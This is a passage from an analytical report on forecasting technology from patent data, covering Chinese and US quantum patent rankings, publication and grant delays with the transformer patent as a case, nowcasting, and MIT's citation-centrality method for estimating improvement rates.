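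Citation weighting is meant to correct for the uneven value of patents. One common version gives each patent one point plus one for every forward citation. In Alex's data, China had 23,360 patents and the United States had 8,935, so China led by 2.6 to 1 on a simple count. But the US patents had received 71,755 citations and the Chinese patents 44,612, so the United States led the weighted count by 80,690 points to 67,972.

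### The national ranking in quantum patents

The usual alternative to counting every patent family is to count only international ones. The European Patent Office (EPO) and OECD count a family as international if its owner has filed at two or more patent offices, at the EPO, or under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. In their figures for 2005–2024, the two counts give different rankings.

| Location of applicant | All families | International families | International share |
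|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16,285 | 947 | 6 percent |
| United States | 6,443 | 3,330 | 52 percent |
| Member states of the European Patent Convention (EPC) | 2,690 | 2,193 | 82 percent |
| Japan | 2,636 | 1,519 | 58 percent |
| South Korea | 1,608 | 782 | 49 percent |

China has the most quantum patent families, 2.5 times the US total, but ranks fourth in international families, with less than a third as many as the United States, which ranks first. Almost all Chinese applicants filed at a single office, mostly their own. They were still more likely to seek foreign protection for quantum inventions than for others, since only 2 percent of Chinese families across all technologies are international.

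A third ranking has China much further ahead. DeepTech's *MIT最新量子报告* (2026), an article about the 2026 edition of the MIT report, gives 9,790 Chinese filings and 2,423 US filings in 2025, about four to one. These figures almost certainly count filings by patent office. The 2025 edition took its US figures from the US office and its Chinese figures from the Chinese office, and the 2026 edition gives almost the same numbers for 2014 (1,013 instead of 1,011 for China, and 613 for the United States in both). DeepTech also lists WIPO and the EPO alongside the United States and Japan, which makes sense only if the categories are offices.

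Under this method, a Chinese company's application in the United States adds to the US total, and IBM's application in China adds to the Chinese total. An invention whose owner files in both countries, at the EPO and through WIPO counts four times. According to the 2025 edition, China, the United States and WIPO together "controlled" 88 percent of quantum computing patents in 2024. But WIPO processes international applications rather than owning the inventions, and many of those applications repeat national ones.

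Even the percentages depend on which offices the analyst includes. For 2014, the 2025 edition gives China 42 percent of filings, while the 2026 edition gives it about 37 percent of the total for the ten largest categories, although China's own count barely changed between the two editions.

Totals by patent office help show where companies want protection, but they are a poor measure of which country's inventors are most active. QED-C's *Expansion of funding, workforce and commercial engagement*, a press release from a quantum industry consortium, reports that China had 54 percent of filings in 2025. It calls the United States the second-largest "jurisdiction", which suggests that QED-C also counted by office. China's lead in volume is still real, because it also appears in the EPO and OECD count by applicant.

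The word "international" can mislead too. AAU, an association of research universities, wrote in a summary of the US agency's data that inventors in China received the most "international patents" in AI and quantum technology. The agency's quantum figures include families with a grant from any office in the world, so a patent granted only by China's own office counts. China therefore ranks first in "international patents" but fourth in "international patent families".

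### Are international families the better unit?

The EPO and OECD prefer international families because they reduce the effect of national filing habits and select more valuable inventions. Citation data give some support to the claim about value. Within five years of publication, later patents had cited 87 percent of both US international families (2,904 of 3,330) and Chinese ones (822 of 947), compared with 73 percent of US and 56 percent of Chinese families filed at a single office. These percentages will rise because families from 2020 onwards have not yet had a full five years to be cited.

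But the filter discards 21,960 of the 31,700 quantum families, including 8,539 Chinese families that later patents cited within five years. Those cited Chinese families are almost as numerous as all the international families in the world. Some of the discarded filings exist because Chinese institutions have rewarded staff for patenting, but others protect inventions that their owners plan to sell only in China. A company with a very large home market needs foreign patents less than a Dutch company does.

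ITIF, a US think tank, argues against dismissing Chinese patents. It reports that private firms filed more than half of China's patents in critical technologies, while state-owned enterprises and the government filed only 4 percent. Universities filed another 27 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the United States. These figures weaken the idea that most Chinese filings come from the state, though they don't measure what the patents are worth.

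The ranking depends on how much a single-office family is worth relative to an international one. If it is worth nothing, the United States leads by 3.5 to 1. If the two are worth the same, China leads by 2.5 to 1. The countries draw level when a single-office family is worth about 0.2 of an international family:

*China: 947 + 0.195 × 15,338 ≈ 3,940*

*United States: 3,330 + 0.195 × 3,113 ≈ 3,940*

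Nobody has measured that value well enough to settle the question, and a fairly small change in the assumption reverses the result.

The definition also treats Europe differently, counting a family with a single application at the EPO as international even if the applicant is a German company for which the EPO is the regional office. This helps explain why the EPC states have an international share of 82 percent. A single application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty is also enough, even if the owner later decides not to pursue a patent in any country.

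International families also take longer to identify and can be scarce in a young field. An applicant generally has 12 months from the priority date to file abroad and keep that date, so a family that first appears with one national application may become international later. Universities and start-ups may also be unable to pay for several filings before they know whether anyone will buy the product. About 31 percent of quantum technology families are international, compared with 12 percent across all fields, so the filter excludes a smaller share of them than usual. But the numbers are still small in narrow subjects. The EPO and OECD found only 33 international families on quantum memories and 286 on quantum error correction in twenty years. At about 14 families a year for error correction, chance alone would typically move the annual count by about a quarter.

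Counting all families, and analysing each country separately, is usually better for finding early signs of research. International families are more useful for judging which inventions companies expect to sell in several markets. If the two series grow at different rates, the forecaster should find out why before using either. The number of international families can rise because inventors are producing more inventions, or because the same inventors have begun to file abroad.

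Weighting patents by citations does not make countries comparable. EPO and OECD warn that national laws and citation habits can strongly influence citation counts. US applicants must tell the patent office about relevant earlier work they know of, which leads to long reference lists. Inventors and examiners also tend to know their own country's patents best. If patents in one country list 20 references and patents in another list 5, and most references are domestic, the first country's patents will receive about four times as many citations on average when filings are steady. The gap in Alex's data is roughly that size, with an average of 8.0 citations for US patents and 1.9 for Chinese patents. National citation practices could therefore account for much of the difference, though the data do not show how much.

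Growth in domestic filing has the opposite effect. As Chinese inventors file more patents, earlier Chinese patents receive more citations, even if nobody abroad uses them. An analyst can count only foreign citations, but this penalises patents that exist only in Chinese, which foreign examiners may never read. Another method divides each patent's citations by the average for patents from the same office, year and field. This makes it easier to pick out the important patents within a country, but it sets every country's average to one, so it cannot show which country's patents are better.

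## Correcting for the delay before patents become visible

Patent counts describe the past, however carefully an analyst chooses the patents. Most of the newest inventions in a patent database are about 18 months old, and some measures keep changing for more than six years. A forecaster can leave out the incomplete years or estimate what is missing, but neither correction shows what the hidden patents cover.

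### Where the time goes

The delay between invention and filing is usually unknown because nobody records the date of an idea, but it is probably short for most patented inventions. The OECD manual reports evidence that companies file early because they can withdraw the application later if the invention disappoints.

The 18-month publication delay affects every unit an analyst might count. A few applications appear sooner because some patent offices, such as Japan's, let applicants request early publication. US applications whose owners opted out of publication appear later, if at all.

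Applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty add a further delay. The owner generally has 30 months from the priority date to choose the countries in which to continue, and offices take about six more months to publish that choice. Analysts therefore have to wait about 36 months to know which international applications reached the EPO. Counts of international families avoid this delay because the treaty application is enough for a family to be counted, and WIPO publishes it at 18 months.

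Counts of granted patents lag behind filings because each application must first be examined. *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026), testimony by the USPTO's director, puts average total pendency, the time from filing to a final decision, at 27.9 months in February 2026, up from 26.2 months in January 2025. *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that by August the average wait had grown by 11 percent since January 2025, which would be about 29 months based on the director's January figure.

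These averages understate the delay that matters to a forecaster. According to the USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*, they are measured from the date the applicant files the application, which can be a year after the priority date. Adding 12 months to 27.9 gives about 40 months from priority to decision. *The Worldwide Count of Priority Patents* (de Rassenfosse, Dernis et al., 2012) also puts the delay for US grants at 40 months. The office's traditional measure also leaves out applications whose owners requested another round of examination.

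Pendency can also rise when the office is working through its backlog, because the published average covers cases closed in the past three months and closing many old ones raises it. Squires attributes the recent increase to a drive to clear the oldest applications. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long an application filed today will wait.

Citations take the longest to become visible. If an inventor files an improvement on the day a patent application is published, the citation becomes visible 18 months later, three years after the first invention's priority date. Analysts who count citations received within five years of publication, as the EPO and OECD did for quantum patents, must wait six and a half years from the priority date for a full count.

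Published reports add a further delay. The EPO and OECD study came out in 2025 and ends with families first published in 2024, most of which have priority dates between mid-2022 and mid-2023. In December 2026, nearly all the inventions in the study are at least three and a half years old.

### The transformer, date by date

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, relies on attention, a mechanism that relates each position in a sequence, such as a word in a sentence, to the others. It can process positions in parallel, so it trains faster than earlier designs, which worked through a sentence one step at a time. Google patented the transformer, and its researchers described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which reported better machine translation with much less training time.

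| Date | Event | Months after priority date |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | First provisional US application (priority date) | 0 |
| 12 June 2017 | Paper appears online | 0.7 |
| 4 August 2017 | Second provisional application | 2 |
| 23 May 2018 | International application | 12 |
| 28 June 2018 | Full US application | 13 |
| 29 November 2018 | Application becomes public | 18 |
| 22 October 2019 | USPTO grants patent 10,452,978 | 29 |
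| 21 July 2020 | USPTO grants a second patent on the design | 38 |
| 10 October 2023 | Canada grants its patent | 77 |

*Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), the second US patent, gives the filing dates and the date of the paper. The Canadian patent (Google, 2023) gives the day of first public inspection, which falls in the same month as the US publication. Patent Leaderboard's web page on one of the inventors, *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, lists the first US grant.

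The transformer patent application gave no early warning, because it became public in November 2018, more than 17 months after the paper. By then OpenAI had released its first GPT model and Google had released BERT, both language models built on the transformer. Even then, a keyword search might have missed the application, since neither the title nor the abstract of the later US patent contains the word "transformer".

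A chart drawn afterwards by priority date places the patent in May 2017, 20 days before the paper, so the patent appears to lead the paper. Anyone testing whether patents would have predicted an advance must therefore use the date each patent became visible, even when the chart uses priority dates.

The family also shows why publication dates can mislead. The European Patent Office published a further European application, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023), in March 2023, almost six years after the priority date. A count of applications by publication year would include it as a new transformer filing in 2023, although the invention dates from 2017.

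### Truncation, and where to cut the series

Truncation is the false drop at the end of a patent series, caused by applications that owners have filed but offices have not yet published or granted. The table shows how it would look in the spring 2026 edition of PATSTAT, which the EPO extracted in mid-February 2026. The example is a hypothetical technology whose inventors file 20 percent more patent families each year, spread evenly over the months.

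| Priority year | Families filed | Families visible | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| 2022 | 1,200 | 1,200 | +20 percent |
| 2023 | 1,440 | 1,440 | +20 percent |
| 2024 | 1,728 | 1,080 | −25 percent |
| 2025 | 2,074 | 0 | −100 percent |

The field kept growing, but the database holds nothing with a priority date after mid-August 2024, apart from early publications that this example ignores. If the analyst counted grants instead, the false decline would begin around 2022 and look more gradual, because some applications are examined faster than others. A gradual decline is more misleading than a sudden drop to zero because it looks like a technology losing momentum.

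Truncation can also change rankings. Among the European patents with a priority date in 2000 that were visible to the OECD, inventors in Germany had 29 percent and inventors in the United States had 18 percent. Among the patents that the EPO granted during 2000, the United States led with 26 percent to Germany's 21 percent. One likely reason is that foreign applicants usually apply to the EPO a year or more after their first filing, so more of the American inventions from 2000 were still under examination.

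To find the cut-off, take the date of extraction, subtract the delay for the chosen unit, and drop the calendar year in which the result falls, along with all later years. For the spring 2026 edition, the rule gives these limits:

| Unit | Delay after priority date | Last year to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Patent families, including international ones | 18 months | 2023 |
| International applications that enter the EPO | 36 months | 2022 |
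| US grants | About 40 months on average | 2021 |
| Families weighted by five years of citations | 6.5 years | 2018 |

The limit for grants includes years that are too recent, because it is based on an average delay and many slower applications are still undecided by then. Triadic families, which require applications in Europe and Japan and a grant in the United States, show how long the slowest cases can take. The OECD manual puts their delay at about three years, but OECD statisticians using a June 2007 database marked every figure from 1998 onwards as an estimate.

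Two adjustments recover some recent information without any estimating. Analysts can compare equal parts of each year, such as January to July 2024 with January to July 2023, since both periods are fully visible. For grants or citations, they can count only those that occur within a fixed time, such as patents granted within 36 months of the priority date. The second method still fails if the patent office speeds up or slows down.

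### Estimating the missing years

Nowcasting means estimating the present or the recent past from partial data. In its simplest form, an analyst works out what share of a year's filings is usually visible at this point and divides by it:

*estimated filings = visible filings ÷ usual visible share*

If 400 families are visible and the share usually visible by this point is 40 percent, the estimated total is 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. If that share has varied between 35 and 45 percent in past years, the estimate could be from 889 to 1,143. Chance adds more uncertainty, because the 400 visible families may be slightly more or fewer than 40 percent of the total. Combining the two gives a range of roughly 870 to 1,170. If the previous year's total was 900, the change in filings could be anything from a 3 percent fall to a 30 percent rise.

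Small fields fare much worse. With 20 visible families the estimate is 50, and chance alone gives a range of about 33 to 67.

The calculation also underestimates growth when a field starts to grow quickly, which is when a forecaster most needs to notice it. The visible filings are mostly from early in the year, while a fast-growing field files more of its patents late in the year. Suppose the analyst learned the 40 percent share when filings were steady, and the field then begins to double every year. Only about 32 percent of the year's filings are now visible, so dividing by 0.4 gives a total 20 percent too low.

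The OECD developed a more elaborate method for applications to the EPO. Many of these begin as international applications, which become public at 18 months, long before anyone can see whether their owners have continued to the EPO. The method assumes that owners will continue at about the same rate as in the previous year, or the average of the previous two:

*transfer rate = international applications that entered the EPO ÷ all international applications that could have entered it*

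*estimated EPO applications = new international applications × transfer rate + direct EPO applications*

The manual gives a transfer rate of 62 percent for 2006, so 10,000 new international applications imply 6,200 entries to the EPO. If owners become more selective and the true rate falls to 55 percent, only 5,500 enter and the estimate is 13 percent too high. The first step estimates the figure for two years ago, and the second repeats the procedure for the following year, using whatever data are available.

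In *Nowcasting Patent Indicators*, Dernis (2007) reports that this method gives "robust estimates" up to two years before the present, instead of four. It works less well for countries with few patents and for emerging economies, where both the level and the growth of filings are hard to predict. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also call the results for such countries imprecise. A method that works for Germany's total filings may likewise fail for a new type of quantum computer, which has few patents and no settled trend.

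Patent offices also forecast their own workload. Regressions on past filings extrapolate established trends. The EPO and Japan's office also survey applicants about how many patents they expect to file. These surveys pick up changes of plan sooner but may be less accurate in normal times. Current office totals offer a partial check on nowcasts. The USPTO received about 475,000 new applications in the year to September 2025, 2 percent more than the year before, and its director reported this within six months. If a nowcast for all US filings shows a surge in that year, it is probably wrong. But the total does not show which technologies the applications cover.

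Nowcasts based on grants also depend on the patent office working at a steady pace, which the USPTO may not do. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) quotes the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, as saying that AI agents could shorten review to one year. If that happened, patents from several years of applications would be granted close together, and a nowcast based on the old delays would wrongly show a burst of invention. However, GAO found that the office is unlikely to cut its backlog from about 756,000 unexamined applications to its target of under 599,000 before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

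Some applicants also pay the USPTO for faster examination. Crouch reports in *Track One Prioritized Examination* that ordinary applications wait about 21 months for an examiner's first response, while those in the paid program waited an average of 3.5 months. The first grants from any filing year may therefore over-represent owners who wanted a quick decision.

Even an accurate nowcast estimates only the number of patent applications filed. At the end of 2017, a good one might have estimated how many neural network applications inventors had filed that year, but it could not have shown that one of them described the transformer. Analysts also can't see a change of direction within a field, such as language-model patents overtaking those on an older technique, until the applications are public.

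### Why the same delay costs more in a fast field

The 18-month delay is the same for every technology, but much more can happen during it when performance improves quickly. If performance doubles at a regular interval, the gain during the delay is:

*gain = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

| Performance doubles every | Gain in 18 months | Gain in 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
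| One year | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| Four months | 23 times | About 1,000 times |

If a technology's performance doubles every five years, newly published patent applications were filed when performance was about four-fifths of today's level. If it doubles every four months, they were filed when performance was less than a twentieth of today's level, and the applications may concern problems that engineers have since solved or abandoned.

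The warning time left after publication depends on whether patents lead performance by a fixed number of years or by a fixed amount of progress. Suppose filings rise two doublings before the improvement they signal. In the slowest of the three technologies, the lead is ten years, and the forecaster has eight and a half years left after publication. In the one whose performance doubles every year, the lead is two years, and six months remain. In the fastest, the lead is eight months, so the improvement arrives ten months before the patents become visible.

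Alternatively, some steps may take the same time however fast performance is rising. Building a factory or a new type of machine may take years in any field, and patents on the equipment would then give similar advance notice in every field. This is more plausible for hardware than for software, where a company can put a new method to use within weeks.

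## Estimating how fast a technology improves from its patents

Patent counts mostly reflect research spending, and they arrive late, but a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has found a way to use patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change* recounts that Christopher Magee, an engineer there, began collecting measurements of these speeds in 2003. Around 2010 he turned to US patents, hoping to estimate the speeds without decades of performance data. His group found that the number of patents on a technology is almost no help in estimating its speed, but that the position of those patents in the network of citations helps a good deal.

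### The number of patents and the speed of improvement

The group describes a technology's progress with an exponential curve:

*performance = starting performance × e^(K × years)*

K is the improvement rate, and performance doubles every 0.69 ÷ K years. At a K of 0.35, it doubles about every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips. The group writes this rate as "35 percent a year", but growth compounds continuously, so performance actually rises 42 percent in a year. The gap between the two figures is small for slow technologies and very large for fast ones.

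Christopher Benson, who worked on the method as a graduate student, told MIT News that there was "almost zero correlation" between how many patents a technology has and how fast it improves. He said 3-D printing had only 300 to 500 patents but was improving as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the patents and measured improvement rates for all 28 technologies in the group's early work, including rates of 37.6 percent for 3-D printing and 36.3 percent for computer processors.

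Benson's phrase is slightly too strong. Across the 28 technologies in that list, the correlation between the number of patents and the improvement rate is about 0.34. The number of patents therefore accounts for roughly 12 percent of the variation in improvement rates, and with so few technologies even that may be due to chance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extends the comparison to 1,757 technologies and puts the share at 2.4 percent, though its improvement rates are themselves estimated from patents.

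These comparisons use the total number of patents on each technology. They rule out using that total to rank technologies by how fast they improve, but they do not test whether a surge of filings within one technology comes before an acceleration in its improvement.

### From a technology to a score

The first step is to define a technology by what it does and the knowledge it draws on. Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) both produce pictures of the inside of the body, but CT relies on X-rays and MRI on magnetic fields, so they count as two technologies.

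Analysts collect a technology's patents by looking for overlap between two classification systems. US examiners used to give each patent both US and international codes. For remote flight control, Benson and Magee (2016), in *Using Enhanced Patent Data for Future-Oriented Technology Analysis*, took patents with a US code for controlling vehicles and the international code for aeroplanes and helicopters. They found 328 patents and estimated that about 85 percent were relevant. They accept a set if more than 65 percent of its patents are relevant.

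Each patent then receives a score for citation centrality, which measures how often the patent lies on citation paths between earlier and later patents. The raw score is the number of paths back to earlier patents multiplied by the number of paths forward to later ones. For example, if patent D cites B and C, and B cites A, three paths lead back from D (to B, to C, and through B to A). If E and F cite D, and G cites E, three paths lead forward. D's raw score is 3 × 3 = 9, although only two patents cite it directly. A patent that cites many others but is never cited scores zero.

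Like simple citation counts, raw scores favour older patents and fields with long reference lists. Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, explain how the group corrects for this. A computer makes 1,000 copies of the US citation network and shuffles the citations in each, while keeping the number of citations between every pair of groups, defined by class and year, the same. The analyst compares the patent's real score with its scores in the shuffled copies:

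*z = (real score − average shuffled score) ÷ standard deviation of shuffled scores*

If D scores 900 in the real network and 600 on average in the shuffled ones, with a standard deviation of 150, its z is 2. The analyst then ranks D against all patents from the same year. If its z is higher than 90 percent of theirs, its final score is 0.9.

New patents have no forward citations yet, so the group gives each one the average score of the patents it cites. This avoids the long wait for citations because a patent's references are fixed at grant. US grants still take about 40 months, however.

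### The equation

The average score of a technology's patents is X. For 30 technologies with measured performance, the group regressed the logarithm of the improvement rate on X and obtained:

*K = exp(6.217·X − 4.974) · exp(σ²/2)*

The last factor corrects for the use of logarithms, which pulls the estimate below the true average. Rezazadegan and colleagues describe σ as the spread of scores within the technology, but scores between 0 and 1 typically vary too little to raise the result by more than about 4 percent. The correction in the group's published estimates is between 12 and 17 percent, which looks more like the standard adjustment for a regression's error.

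At X = 0.5, the exponent is 3.109 − 4.974 = −1.865, and e^−1.865 is 0.155. Multiplying by a correction of 1.12 gives a K of 0.17. The table uses the same correction throughout.

| X | K | Yearly growth in performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.2 times | 4 years |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 8 times | 4 months |

Because X is in an exponent, small errors in it can cause large errors in the estimated rate. If the relevant patents on a technology average 0.7, but 29 percent of the set consists of irrelevant patents that average 0.5, X drops to 0.64 and the estimated rate falls by 30 percent.

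### How well the estimates fit

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) found in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* that centrality accounts for 64 percent of the variation in improvement rates (a correlation of 0.8). They chose it over other measures by cross-validation. For each measure, they fitted the regression to a random half of the 30 technologies and predicted the rates of the other half, then repeated this with different halves and with patent data ending in different years. Centrality predicted best, and its accuracy depended least on which technologies and years they used.

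The estimates for individual technologies are rougher than the overall fit suggests. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the measured and estimated rate of improvement for each technology.

| Technology | Measured rate (percent a year) | Estimated rate (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless communication | 50.4 | 42.5 |
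| MRI | 47.5 | 34.3 |
| Computer processors | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| Electronic computation | 33.0 | 102.0 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3 | 12.4 |
| Superconductivity | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Wind turbines | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Permanent magnets | 4.8 | 17.9 |
| Hybrid corn | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The method is good at separating fast-improving technologies from slow ones. Eight of the ten technologies with the highest estimated rates were also among the ten with the highest measured rates. The method correctly places MRI far ahead of wind turbines, although wind has more patents. The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies.

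The logarithms of the measured rates deviate from the formula with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If a new technology resembles the 30, its true rate should therefore fall within a factor of roughly 3.5 of the estimate 95 percent of the time. At X = 0.5, K could be anywhere between 4 and 55 percent, a doubling time of between 16 years and 15 months. With an interval this wide, the formula can suggest which of two technologies will improve faster when their scores are far apart, but it can't forecast when either will reach a given level.

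Each measured rate is the slope of a line through a record of best performance, and some of those records are short, with five points for 3-D printing and six for MRI. The record for passenger aircraft runs from 1926 to 1975, ending a year before the group's patent data begin. A formula that matches that rate using later patents classifies the technology but does not forecast its progress. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) did report that an older measure, based on citations and the age of patents, seemed to predict rates more than ten years ahead. That claim depends on each technology's rate staying roughly constant.

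It is also unclear why centrality should correlate with faster improvement. Benson and Magee reject the idea that well-cited patents cause faster progress, and suggest that a common cause, such as the importance of the inventions, drives both. The design of the technology may be another cause, since progress should be slower if changing one component forces engineers to redesign others. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, estimated the number of such interactions by counting six keywords in the patents of 27 technologies, and found that those with fewer interactions tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56. If a stable feature like this determines the rate of improvement, it would explain why patents from one period can correlate with performance in another.

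### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

The 30 technologies cover less than 15 percent of US patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee therefore divided 97 percent of the patent system into 1,757 technologies and applied the equation to each. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports estimated improvement rates from 2 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216 percent, for a type of system that exchanges information over several channels. More than 80 percent of the technologies improve by less than 25 percent a year. Magee said those improving faster than chips are mostly based on software and algorithms.

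The estimates at the top of the range are the least reliable. A rate of 216 percent would multiply performance by about 2.4 billion in ten years, and it is hard to think of a measure of information exchange that has grown that fast. That rate corresponds to an X of about 0.9, but the highest X among the 30 technologies was 0.78, for electronic computation, and the next highest was 0.675. The equation was therefore fitted to only one technology in this range, and it overestimated that technology's rate threefold.

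None of the 30 technologies is software in its own right. Anuraag Singh, the study's lead author, said that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods. The group had to estimate the most striking improvement rates because it lacked these measurements, and nobody can check the estimates without them.

### The closest estimates for AI and quantum computing

The technologies named in the study's tables include none for neural networks or quantum devices, so a forecaster has to look for near neighbours.

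The most direct estimate for neural networks comes from the 2016 chapter. It uses the older formula:

*K = −31.1285 + 0.0155 × average publication year + 0.1406 × average citations in the first three years*

Benson and Magee started from "neuromorphic chips" on *MIT Technology Review*'s list of breakthrough technologies for 2014, and widened the subject to computing that resembles the brain. They found 361 patents granted by July 2013, of which 71 percent were relevant, and estimated a K of 0.41. At that rate, performance would double every 20 months, or every 16 to 27 months given their rough margin of 10 percentage points. The estimate for neural networks is about the same as the rates for 3-D printing and water purification. They had no measured rate for neural networks to compare with this estimate, and the patents predate most of the field's growth.

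The older formula is also biased toward technologies with recent patents. If a technology keeps producing patents and their average publication date moves forward by a year, its estimated rate of improvement rises by about 1.6 percentage points, even if the technology isn't improving any faster. The formula also gave nuclear fusion and food engineering rates of about −10 percent a year, which Benson and Magee interpreted as very slow improvement, below 5 percent. The newer equation cannot produce a negative rate.

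Electronic computation is the closest of the 30 technologies to the hardware that runs AI. Its measured rate of 33 percent a year means a 27-fold improvement in ten years. The rate estimated from its patents, 102 percent a year, means a 27,000-fold improvement, which is 1,000 times too high.

Rezazadegan and colleagues applied the newer equation to branches of AI, using 19,978 US patents granted up to September 2020. They first tried a search method from WIPO, but many of the most central patents it returned had little to do with the branch they were studying. They switched to a stricter method from the OECD and searched for keywords only in abstracts and claims, because many patents mention AI in their background section without using it. They identified rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning (learning how to learn) and knowledge representation as important for future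 progress.

The method is indirect because AI has no all-round measure of performance. Accuracy, speed, energy use, bias and ease of explanation all matter, and MLPerf, a widely used set of tests, covers only speed. The estimates may rank the branches of AI correctly, but this can't be checked because no branch has a measured rate of improvement. The estimate for multi-task learning looks right, since today's language models handle many tasks with a single network. Rule-based machine learning has had no comparable rise.

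The technology in the set closest to quantum computing is superconductivity, because many quantum computers use superconducting circuits. Its estimated improvement rate of 11.3 percent a year is close to the measured 9.5 percent, but the measured rate is for the critical temperature, below which a material conducts electricity without resistance. A higher critical temperature does not by itself lower the error rate of a quantum operation. The record also has only seven points, from 1970 to 1995, and fits an exponential curve worse than any other in the set. Much of the rise came in 1986 and 1987, when physicists discovered a new family of superconductors.

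### Hybrid corn, where patenting habits changed

Corn is an unusually clean test case because patents on hybrid varieties report their yields, and US state universities run field trials of commercial seeds. Barry and colleagues collected 2,935 corn patents, entered the yields from 70 of them by hand, and compared them with trials in Illinois, Kentucky and Ohio. Yields improved by between 1.2 and 2.4 percent a year, depending on the source.

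They then estimated the rate from the patents alone, using the 2015 formula and one that Triulzi and Magee presented in 2016, which combined centrality with the growth in the number of highly cited patents. They applied both formulas to hybrids, to the inbred lines that breeders cross to make them, and to the two together.

| Patents included | 2015 formula (percent a year) | 2016 formula (percent a year) |
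|---|---|---|
| Hybrids, filed to 2005 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hybrids, filed to 2013 | 51 | 2,850 |
| Inbred lines, filed to 2005 | −1.6 | 16.6 |
| Inbred lines, filed to 2013 | 7.8 | 26.7 |
| Both, filed to 2005 | −1.5 | 4.3 |
| Both, filed to 2013 | 24.9 | 16.2 |

Only one of the twelve estimates falls within the measured range. Barry and colleagues take that estimate as evidence that the 2016 formula works when the patent data are sound. That is generous, because they already knew the measured rate when they judged which patents were sound. The hybrids filed up to 2005 included no highly cited patents, so half of the formula contributed nothing.

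The failures occurred because patent counts and references rose while corn improved no faster. From 2008, the number of hybrid patents filed each year rose from about 50 to about 200. The average number of references per patent had already risen from two before 1998 to nine after 2003. Two companies, Pioneer and Monsanto, held 75 percent of the patents, so a change in their filing policy could change the whole field's statistics. Among citations to Pioneer's varieties in the Kentucky trials, 84 percent came from other Pioneer patents.

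The 2016 formula exaggerated the change because it multiplied the growth rate of highly cited patents by 10 and put the result in an exponent. If that growth rate goes from 0 to 0.5, the estimated improvement rate rises 158-fold.

The group's later work solves part of this problem. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee dropped the growth term and adopted the shuffled networks partly to correct for changes in patenting. A general rise in the number of references now appears in both the real network and the shuffled copies, so it largely cancels out. The new equation gives hybrid corn an improvement rate of 4.8 percent a year, against a measured 1.2 percent. That is still four times too high, the largest relative miss among the 30 technologies, but the estimate no longer becomes enormous. The result is not an independent test, because hybrid corn is one of the technologies the group used to fit the equation.

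The corn patents also provided a test of whether citations identify better inventions. Among the 70 patents, varieties that beat their rivals by a wider margin received more citations in total. They did not receive more in the first three years, and one statistical model showed slightly fewer. The early citations used in the 2015 formula were therefore a poor sign of quality in this field. The newer equation avoids waiting for citations, but it relies on the assumption that good inventions build on central ones.

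### What has happened since

Researchers have since used centrality to estimate improvement rates in other fields, including gene editing, in *Pre-existing technological core and roots for the CRISPR breakthrough*, and medical devices that treat patients with energy, in *Technological Improvement Rates and Evolution of Energy-Based Therapeutics*. These studies show the method is easy to apply, but testing it would require measuring the performance of technologies outside the 30 after 2015 and comparing the results with estimates from earlier patents.

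New estimates also cannot follow the original method exactly, because PatentsView stopped reporting the old US classification codes in May 2015 and the overlap method no longer works for newer patents. Rezazadegan and colleagues had to build their patent sets with keywords and other codes, but the equation they used came from sets built the old way. If the new searches find patents that are more or less central than the old method would have found, the estimated rates will shift for reasons unrelated to the technology.

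The method also uses only US patents. Rezazadegan and colleagues defend this by arguing that important inventions usually reach the US patent office eventually. That assumption was reasonable for the 30 technologies but is weaker for a field like quantum computing, where most patent families come from China and few of those lead to filings abroad.

The inventors of the method now have a commercial interest in it. They have founded a company, TechNext, to develop it for business and government clients, and have applied for a patent on it. Their early advice was more cautious. Benson said of the 2015 version, "I don't see it as something to hand out to the masses". The 2016 chapter recommends combining the estimates with expert judgement. It gives the example of information security, where defences may improve by 45 percent a year without any drop in break-ins, because attackers improve too.

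The most restrictive assumption for a forecaster is that a technology improves at a constant rate. Benson and Magee argue that a technology's rate changes much less over time than rates differ between technologies, which justifies using old patents to project the future. The method is most useful for a technology with no performance record to extrapolate, but even then it gives only a single rate. It doesn't predict when progress will accelerate or stall, as growth-curve forecasts try to do.

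## Predicting when a technology will mature, and cases where patents misled

Forecasters who want to know when a technology will speed up or level off usually fit an S-shaped growth curve to its patent filings. They assume that filings start slowly, accelerate as companies see the prospects, and tail off once inventors have found most of the improvements worth protecting. A technology's position on the curve then shows how mature it is. Other methods use citations to look for new fields or changes in the pace of progress. These methods have had some successes, but in most published tests the researchers already knew the outcome.

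### Fitting a growth curve

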